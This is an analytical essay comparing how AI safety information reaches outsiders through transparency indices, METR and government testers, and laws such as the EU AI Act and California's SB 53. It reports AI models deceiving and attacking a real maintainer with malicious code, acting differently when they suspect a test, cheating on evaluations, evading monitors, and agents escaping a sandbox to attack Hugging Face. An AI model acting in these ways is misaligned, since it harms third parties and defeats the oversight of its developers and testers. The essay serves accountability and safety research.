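The Anthropic figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), which compares the two accounts. The AISI figures come from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, who count preparing an attack as continuing it.

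The different starting points probably explain most of the apparent conflict. A warning worked well before the attack began but hardly at all once it was under way. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum", and AISI's results fit that idea. A reader who saw only one set of results might conclude that a simple reminder solves the problem, from Anthropic's 13%, or that only a direct order does, from AISI's results.

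AISI also paused the replays and asked the model directly about the maintainer. With enough clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When AISI let it continue the task, it attacked anyway. Five of the six other models compared, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often showed the same gap between their answers and their actions. A company could therefore truthfully publish a model's excellent answers to ethical questions and still leave readers with a false idea of how the model behaves when carrying out tasks.

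AISI had access to several companies' models, so it could run a comparison that Anthropic could not easily run. It built 100 simulated hacking tasks and tested eight models on them. Six of the eight sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and Mythos 5 did so most often, so the problem is not confined to one model or company. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reasoning its way to whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they can't confirm this without training details that Anthropic has and AISI lacks.

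The accounts differ most on whether newer models are better. Anthropic reported that its newer models began the attack in between 0% and 13% of replays. AISI also saw improvement, but found that the newer Claude models more often reasoned that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the improvement could come from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. AISI's caution is justified, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test might not behave well in ordinary use. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens any disclosed test result, whether a company publishes it or shows it only to a government.

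GPT-6 Astra presented a related difficulty because it stated, in 89% of its runs on the 100 tasks, that its tools' responses were fabricated. It was correct, since AISI had simulated them. AISI therefore left the model out of its replays of the incident, and advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model states that nothing is real. Mythos 5 had also described its victim as simulated, although the victim was real. A tester who saw only GPT-6 Astra's actions, and not its reasoning, would have recorded the attacks without learning that the model had described the responses as fabricated.

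The accounts also give different impressions of the available safeguards. Anthropic said that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have flagged the attack immediately if they had been on. Järviniemi and colleagues point to Anthropic's own analysis of a separate incident, in which one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate. Both statements can be true because they concern different systems and incidents, but someone who read only the first would be too confident in the safeguards.

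These accounts aren't fully independent, because the two teams worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings before publication. They are still worth more than one account, because each team admitted facts that hurt its own side, even though Anthropic had a reason to dwell on AISI's faulty test and AISI on Anthropic's model. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is stronger language than it used in its August statement. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, whose review could show whether AISI and Anthropic left out anything important.

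### Why government testers are useful

A government institute can handle details that are too hazardous to publish. If Northlake's safeguards fail against a particular sequence of prompts, the institute can receive the sequence, repeat the attack and check that Northlake has fixed the weakness. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release tests.

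The institutes also employ people who can judge whether a test is sound. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It has also shown that agents do better when testers let them use more computing power, so a company that sets a low limit may understate what its model can do. A policymaker reading a model report would be unlikely to notice either problem.

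Access to classified knowledge is the government institutes' hardest advantage to match. Suppose Northlake's model gives a detailed answer about producing a pathogen. An academic biologist might find the answer plausible, while a government scientist who knows the secret history of a weapons programme could recognise that the method had failed, or that the model had supplied the step that everyone who tried had failed to work out. Neither Northlake nor private evaluators without clearance can make that judgement. Because the history is secret, the public would have to accept the scientist's conclusion without seeing the reasons.

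### How easily the access can end

Voluntary access proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the White House's explanation: "Because they’re American companies". According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which draws on Politico, adds that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

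The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's study of 23 October includes 300 simulated runs of Mythos 5.1 with the model's full reasoning, so the institute did get substantial access. The voluntary system arguably recovered within weeks, but an institute that receives a model weeks late may miss the period before release, when its findings could still delay the launch or give hospitals and banks time to prepare.

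Having two institutes provides a partial backup. CAISI could still test the American models while AISI waited, so at least one government knew about them. AISI is a weaker backup for CAISI, because nearly all the companies with agreements are American and the British government can't replace access that Washington blocks. CAISI's priorities can also change. NIST states that the older agreements were rewritten to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, and a later administration could rewrite them again.

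A law could give the institutes a right to test, alongside the reporting duties that some governments have already created. However, testers need willing help from companies, and a law might reduce it. Companies now volunteer more than a law would probably require, including conversations with their engineers and access to models without safeguards, and they might offer only the minimum once lawyers became involved. But voluntary testing has the same weakness as METR's pilot, since the companies with the most to hide can drop out.

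The public also cannot check how well the institutes do their work. Nobody outside government can say whether CAISI's 40 evaluations were thorough, or whether any changed a company's plans. AISI publishes far more, but like METR it depends on staying on good terms with the companies. Its reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that this dependence has not stopped it from publishing findings that embarrass them. For each test, the institutes could list the model, the dates, the safeguards in force and whether the company accepted the findings. This would answer much of the criticism without revealing anything hazardous.

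Staffing limits what the institutes can examine. AISI pays less than the private sector, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has recruited well, and its researchers cover biology, hacking, persuasion, fraud and other subjects. It has eased the problem by giving away its testing software, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies that could share the work. But more testers don't automatically make testing safer. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. According to Anthropic, AISI has now promised to run this kind of test without internet access until it has stronger controls. This protects outsiders but may make some tests less realistic.

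### One point in the Stanford index

The Stanford index gives developers one point for disclosing whether they coordinate with governments, regardless of how much access the governments get. A developer that lets AISI run hundreds of tests with the safeguards off can earn the same point as IBM, which reported no coordination.

The separate indicator on testing before release is more useful because it requires disclosure of the terms under which testers worked, which Anthropic did not provide. Readers could use those terms to judge how much to infer from an institute's silence about a model. AISI's silence would be mildly reassuring if it had three weeks with the final version and the right to publish, but would mean almost nothing if it had three days with an early snapshot and needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

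## Laws that send safety information to regulators

Companies can withdraw from voluntary testing, but four laws require the developers of the most capable models to give safety information to a public authority: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In early December 2026, only the AI Act and SB 53 were in force.

The AI Act sets out its duties on advanced models in general terms, and companies can show how they meet them by signing a Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the detailed commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act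 obligations*.

The three state laws share most of their wording. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July.

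### Who has to report, and to whom

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most safety duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Who receives the reports | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency; the attorney general also gets incident reports |
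| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If lives are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Trade secrets | The AI Office sees the full report; published summaries can leave them out | Companies can redact what they publish | Same as California | Same as California, but an auditor sees the full text |
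| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Position in December 2026 | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits start in 2028 |

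Details of the state laws come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU fine amounts come from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

All four laws focus much more narrowly on severe harm than the Stanford index does. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Under the Code, companies must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss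 of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

The threshold for computing power excludes many companies that pose little danger. IBM trained Granite 3.0 with 5.66 × 10²³ calculations, less than 1/170 of the state threshold. Based on that model alone, IBM would have no duties under the state laws.

The revenue threshold is harder to defend, because a developer's revenue does not change how dangerous its model is. If Northlake trained a model above the computing threshold but earned only $400 million a year, it would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it could publish a report containing only its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. That information is not enough to judge catastrophic risk.

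The maximum penalties also differ greatly. The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros up to 600 million euros. California could fine a company with a turnover of 20 billion dollars at most 1 million dollars per violation, or 0.005% of its turnover.

### The EU model report

Suppose Northlake has signed the Code and wants to sell its new model in Europe. It has to send the AI Office a model report that includes:

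- all test results that help explain the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and, where applicable, human scores
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do
- the limitations of its safeguards, and the kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop
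- its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead.

This is much more than companies usually publish. It includes sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and the evidence that would overturn the conclusion, none of which appeared in any report that Reed and colleagues graded. It also covers information that is very hard to collect for a public scorecard, such as Northlake's plans for developing the model over the next six months and whether the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

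Northlake can't black out trade secrets in the copy it sends to the AI Office, because it may redact only what national security law requires. EU law obliges the AI Office to keep the information confidential.

The deadline is weaker. Northlake has to send the report by the time the model goes on sale, but the Code does not require it to wait for an answer. Northlake can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape. The interim report does not have to include the detailed test results, so the AI Office might not see them until three weeks after customers get access.

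The rules only partly cover internal deployment. Companies commit to running lighter tests throughout a model's development, and the report must describe how the company has used the model so far, including to build or monitor other models. Under the AI Act, a company must also tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced. But a company must file the full report only when it sells the model in Europe, so Northlake might never file one for a model it reserved for its own engineers. The AI Office might then know that the model existed but not what it could do.

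The Code also provides for some verification by requiring independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the process. A company that can't find qualified evaluators after an early search can proceed without them, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account. The evaluators should get enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

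### California's confidential summaries of internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Their published safety frameworks must also explain how they manage these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

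California therefore asks about models that neither index covers and that might never get an EU model report. The first weakness is depth. The law does not specify what a summary must contain. Northlake could perhaps comply by writing:

> We assessed the use of our models by our engineers and found the catastrophic risk to be low.

The sentence omits the model's name, the test, the score and what the engineers were doing. Developers also need to summarise only the assessments they make. A company that made none in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to send, although it could be violating its own framework if it had promised regular assessments.

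California's law also does not guarantee that anyone will act on the summaries. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need the information. It may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries, so federal testers might not see them.

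New York's version is better in two respects. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule, and the regulator may share the summaries with other government bodies. The regulator can also write rules that require more information, so New York could specify the contents of a summary without a new law. Illinois's version also requires the state agency's agreement to updates, but its sharing clause covers only incident reports.

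### How the laws compare with the eight needs

In the table, "public" means a large developer must publish at least a summary, "confidential" means only the authority is sure to receive the information, and "absent" means there is no specific duty to provide it.

| What outsiders need to know | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What the strongest model can do | Confidential | Public for released models; confidential for internal use | Public for released models; confidential for internal use | Public for released models; confidential for internal use |
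| 2. How hard testers tried to draw it out | Confidential | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 3. How the model tends to misbehave | Confidential | Public for released models; confidential for internal use | Public for released models; confidential for internal use | Public for released models; confidential for internal use |
| 4. How well the safeguards hold up | Confidential | Public, but only the company's approach | Public, but only the company's approach | Public, but only the company's approach |
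| 5. How secure the weights are | Confidential | Public, but only the company's approach | Public, but only the company's approach | Public, but only the company's approach |
| 6. What would stop a release, and who could stop it | Confidential | Public | Public | Public |
| 7. What has gone wrong | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| 8. Who has checked, and what they saw | Confidential | Public | Public | Public |

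The EU rules cover all eight needs but guarantee the public very little. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could argue that publishing a summary wasn't necessary, and outsiders would find that hard to dispute without seeing the report.

The state laws require companies to publish more than the EU does, but in less detail. On item 6, for example, a company has to publish how it sets its danger thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but it does not have to name the person who can stop the release. On item 8, it has to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, which might reveal nothing about their access. The EU and the states differ most in the elicitation row.

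New York and California require published frameworks to cover the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks as identical. However, New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California's law omits that phrase. Whether the phrase makes a difference will depend on how the regulator applies it.

The three states' redaction rules also differ from the EU's. Companies can remove text from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The laws don't routinely require companies to show the regulator the full version, so the state may have to accept a company's word that a redaction was justified.

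Employees could fill some of these gaps. California law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the protection doesn't clearly cover the conversations with METR that Tomek Korbak says led to his dismissal from OpenAI, though California's general whistleblower law may also apply. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

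### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had given the model that rating. AllMind AI's *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law* reports OpenAI's answer that the model didn't need those safeguards. The Midas Project argued that even if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

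The allegation remains unproven. The California attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", and Fortune described an investigation only as a possibility.

The case shows that SB 53 adds legal enforcement, which a scorecard lacks. The Future of Life Institute's graders can lower a company's grade if they think it has broken its framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a breach. An outsider who finds a contradiction between a framework and a release can report it to the attorney general.

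But companies write these frameworks themselves. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. It is easier to catch a company breaking a promise of particular safeguards at a particular score than a promise of "appropriate measures", so the law could push companies towards vaguer frameworks, which would be worse for evaluators and auditors. Companies can also change a framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

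### An incident that California's law did not cover

The Hugging Face attack of 2026 is stronger evidence of a gap in the law. OpenAI's agent exploited a software vulnerability to escape its testing environment and reached the internet. In an August letter to OpenAI, sent with other states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that the company had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement.

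The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

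The attack on Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, and exploiting a software flaw isn't clearly the same as deceiving the developer. An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators' changes included limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The narrower definition spares companies from reporting every odd laboratory result, but it also excludes near misses, which regulators could learn from before anyone is hurt.

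New York and Illinois use the same four categories. They require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that companies don't have to report.

Under the EU Code, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. Companies commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. They send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The reports cover the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. They go to the authorities, not the public, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

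OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier version of SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen the law.

### The EU's first months of enforcement

The EU's duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now request information, test models, require safeguards, impose fines, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

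A separate package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, has delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. These rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over advanced models.

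So far the AI Office has relied mainly on private "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a company's risk assessments and asks for improvements. The European Commission calls these a "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough. This may be sensible, since companies are more likely to discuss a weakness openly if doing so doesn't immediately lead to a fine. But the Commission's account of the dialogues does not name any company or describe any resulting change, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the dialogues have led companies to improve their tests.

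One public detail of companies' practice is the three-week limit on outside testers' access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported to the Future of Life Institute. Three weeks is 15 business days, while the Code's example is at least 20. This doesn't prove that either company broke a commitment, because the 20 days are an example and testers may also do useful work without access to the model. The AI Office could still investigate the discrepancy.

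The AI Office may lack the staff to investigate many such questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030. Model reports with full test results and random samples are useful only if the office's staff have the time and expertise to read them.

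### Illinois's independent audits

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois law will require the large developers it covers to hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois was the first state to require this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Among the four regimes, only Illinois requires an outside audit of whether a company has complied with the law. The EU relies instead on outside evaluators to test models and on the AI Office's own powers.

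A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. The final law does not require them.

Illinois law lets an auditor see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The law does not specify whether the auditor may run the company's models, interview its staff or inspect its computing records, so the auditor and the company could disagree about whether these are necessary.

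The auditor then has to report:

- whether the company substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation
- how good its internal controls are, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the rules
- how the auditor worked, what kinds of information they reviewed and what conflicts of interest they had.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state. The law does not require companies to give the state an unredacted report, so only the auditor and the company are sure to see the full findings. The Illinois General Assembly nonetheless exempted any unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests.

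Northlake might promise in its framework to repeat its biology test after every major update and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. An auditor who found three updates but only two test records would have to report the deviation if it was material. This is an advance on a scorecard, whose makers see only the promise. But the audit concerns compliance, so the auditor would not have to judge whether 60% was a sensible threshold or whether the testers had tried hard enough.

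The audit may extend further than this, because it covers the law's whole section on frameworks and transparency, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check compliance with that ban, an auditor would need at least some evidence that the company's published safety claims were true. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the required audit does not cover it, although the auditor could check whether the company followed its own procedures for responding to incidents.

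Independence could also be a problem. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire someone else the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The ban on financial interests could also exclude some of the most experienced candidates. METR, for example, accepts free computing credit from the companies whose models it tests, and a court or regulator would have to decide whether that counts as a financial interest.

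These audits could resemble level 2 of the AI Assurance Levels if auditors interpret their access broadly. If companies limit auditors to documents, the audits may be closer to level 1, which relies largely on the company's word.

### How indices and laws influence each other

Wan and colleagues say that Stanford's 2023 index informed the EU's transparency requirements. The 2025 index in turn bases its training-data items on the template that the EU gives companies for summarising that data. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and the EU Code.

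This exchange helps legislators, who get questions that researchers have already tried out on real companies, and it helps companies, which can reuse their answers to the EU template for the index. But training data mostly has little to do with catastrophic risk. The parts of the Code that matter most for safety, such as elicitation and the conditions that would overturn a safety case, have no close counterpart in the Stanford index. Its makers could add indicators on both, although companies might refuse to publish what they now tell the AI Office in confidence.

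The Future of Life Institute uses the law more directly. One of its indicators is whether a company has signed the EU Code, so a company can improve its grade by accepting legal commitments. But the graders can't see the model reports that would show whether the company kept them.

Once new laws require every large developer to publish a safety framework, scoring those companies only on whether they have one will no longer distinguish between them. Index makers could then concentrate on the quality of the frameworks. Illinois's law will help by requiring companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Researchers could compare those summaries across companies and over time without copying the figures by hand, and from 2028 they could also compare them with the auditors' published findings.

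## Public scores and confidential disclosure compared

Safety information reaches outsiders in five ways: through the two public indices, METR's access, government testing and legally required reports. The first four rows of the table apply the opening section's tests of coverage, depth, verification and reach.

| | Stanford index | AI Safety Index | METR's access | Government institutes | Reports required by law |
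|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 13 of 100 indicators match the eight needs | Tests, frameworks and oversight, mixed with wider harms | AI agents misbehaving inside companies | Abilities, misbehaviour and safeguards | All eight needs in the EU; no elicitation in the US states |
| Depth | Yes or no | Letter grades from experts | Use of the models, their raw reasoning and private facts | Use of the models, often with safeguards off | Full test results in the EU; summaries in the states |
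| Verification | Confirms that a company made a statement | Some journalism and outside tests | METR's own tests, but trust on how companies trained the models | The institutes' own tests, with the same gap on training | Outside evaluators in the EU; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Reach | One released model per company | Mainly released models | The strongest internal models, during one month | Released models and some unreleased ones | Mainly released models; brief summaries on internal use |
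| Who sees the information | Everyone | Everyone, except for individual experts' grades | METR, which then writes a public report | Institute staff; AISI publishes much more than CAISI | Regulators; the public gets summaries |
| Who can refuse | Companies can decline to help but still get a score | Companies can ignore the survey but still get a grade | Any company, even partway through | Any company with closed models | No company above the legal thresholds |
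| How to comply without substance | Describe policies and report absences | Sign pledges and publish a polished framework | Answer narrowly and remove awkward details | Hand over an early version for a few days | File a one-sentence summary, where the law allows it |

Nearly all of this information depends on what a company chooses to say or show. Stanford's scorers read companies' statements, METR runs the models companies provide, and the EU's AI Office receives a report the company wrote. The main exceptions come from whistleblowers, journalists and tests of models that anyone can download.

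The channels differ most when a company doesn't want to cooperate. Stanford's researchers score even the companies that ignore them, usually giving them low scores, but those scores reveal little about what secretive companies do. Voluntary reviews such as METR's reveal a great deal, but they leave out any company that declines to take part. Only the laws can compel a company to hand over confidential details, and the American ones require few.

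### Can confidential disclosure replace publication?

The claim that publication is unnecessary needs three premises: many safety details are legitimately confidential, interpreting them takes expertise, and the people who receive the information will act on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which proposes regular audits, argues for the first two but still recommends that auditors publish their conclusions.

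Some details are too sensitive to publish, such as an unfixed security flaw in the system a company uses to confine its AI agents. A reader of Transformer's essay on transparency also worried about leaks to rival companies and hostile states, and expected the problem to grow as governments became more involved with AI companies.

But companies decide for themselves what is sensitive, and they withhold much that isn't. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack shows how much a company can safely disclose. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had missed early signs of trouble and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Neither fact would be much use to an attacker. Companies are justified in waiting some weeks to fix a weakness before disclosing it, and perhaps longer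 to protect commercial secrets, but neither reason justifies withholding everything.

The premise about expertise is stronger. On 26 June 2026 METR (2026) published a review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR normally estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It got three very different answers, depending on how it treated the cheating:

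- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure
- about 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A reader who saw only one of the figures could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

But the public includes experts whom the company did not choose. One of them, Luca Righetti, found that the human score was missing from OpenAI's biology results. Experts with private access can also disagree. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points to a complicating result from Apollo Research, which also had early access. Sol's output mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor's did. Sol may have detected tests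 less often, or detected them without writing this down. Readers could compare the two findings only because both were public.

The weakest premise is that the recipient will act, though some cases support it. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it showed the US government the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, it began with a limited release to a small group of trusted partners.

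Two months earlier, the release of GPT-5.5 had gone differently. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards. The finding led OpenAI to change the safeguards, and OpenAI said that this had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed it. But the institute could not properly test the final version before OpenAI released the model. Nobody independent of OpenAI could say whether the change was good enough, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait until somebody could.

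When a company discloses an incident publicly, people who would not have received a confidential report can act on it. Sabin reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had broken into real systems during testing. They might have said so anyway, but a competitor's admission probably made it easier.

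### Partnership on AI's warning

Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In April 2026 it warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, it argued that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible.

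Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for the study. Smith (2026) explains in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that they assessed four practices, which they divided into 19 processes. The 13 organisations were Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Nine of them are also in the 2025 Stanford index.

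| Practice | Progress by the leading organisations, 2025–2026 | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two entries because Partnership on AI published two conflicting versions of its results. The ratings also measure progress, so an organisation that started from almost nothing could make significant progress and still disclose little.

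The leaders improved most at sharing usage information, which is of little use for assessing catastrophic risk. Incident reporting matters far more, but most of the field made limited progress on it. Partnership on AI concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how common harms or serious incidents are.

The study covers only public documents about models already in use, so it can't show how much companies share privately or whether the private share is growing. The warning about private disclosure is an interpretation of recent commitments and laws. It fits the EU's Code of Practice better than the American state laws, which require large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

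### Can public scores be enough?

The opposite claim is that private access is unnecessary if companies publish enough and someone scores what they publish. Transformer's essay on transparency makes the best case for relying on publication, arguing that it is the only viable check on AI companies where no binding regulation exists. Scores also cost little, cover companies that would never admit an auditor, and let anyone correct a mistake.

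Scorers can assess only the information available to them. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. More indicators wouldn't solve this, because a company could answer each one truthfully and still leave out an important fact.

### Who could have seen the Hugging Face attack coming?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The attack is useful for testing both claims because OpenAI later published the dates when its staff had seen signs of trouble. The table combines Sabin's account with Forlini's (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

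| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| May | Late in the month, a team sees agents reaching the internet without permission | METR warns that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment |
| 26 June | OpenAI begins the limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's system card and METR's review |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | Nothing |
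| 8–13 July | The main part of the attack takes place | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI does not yet know that its agents are responsible | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds the evidence | OpenAI accepts responsibility |

The Stanford index could not have helped because its latest edition did not score the models involved in the attack. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that this edition scored OpenAI on o3. An internal research model was the main driver of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

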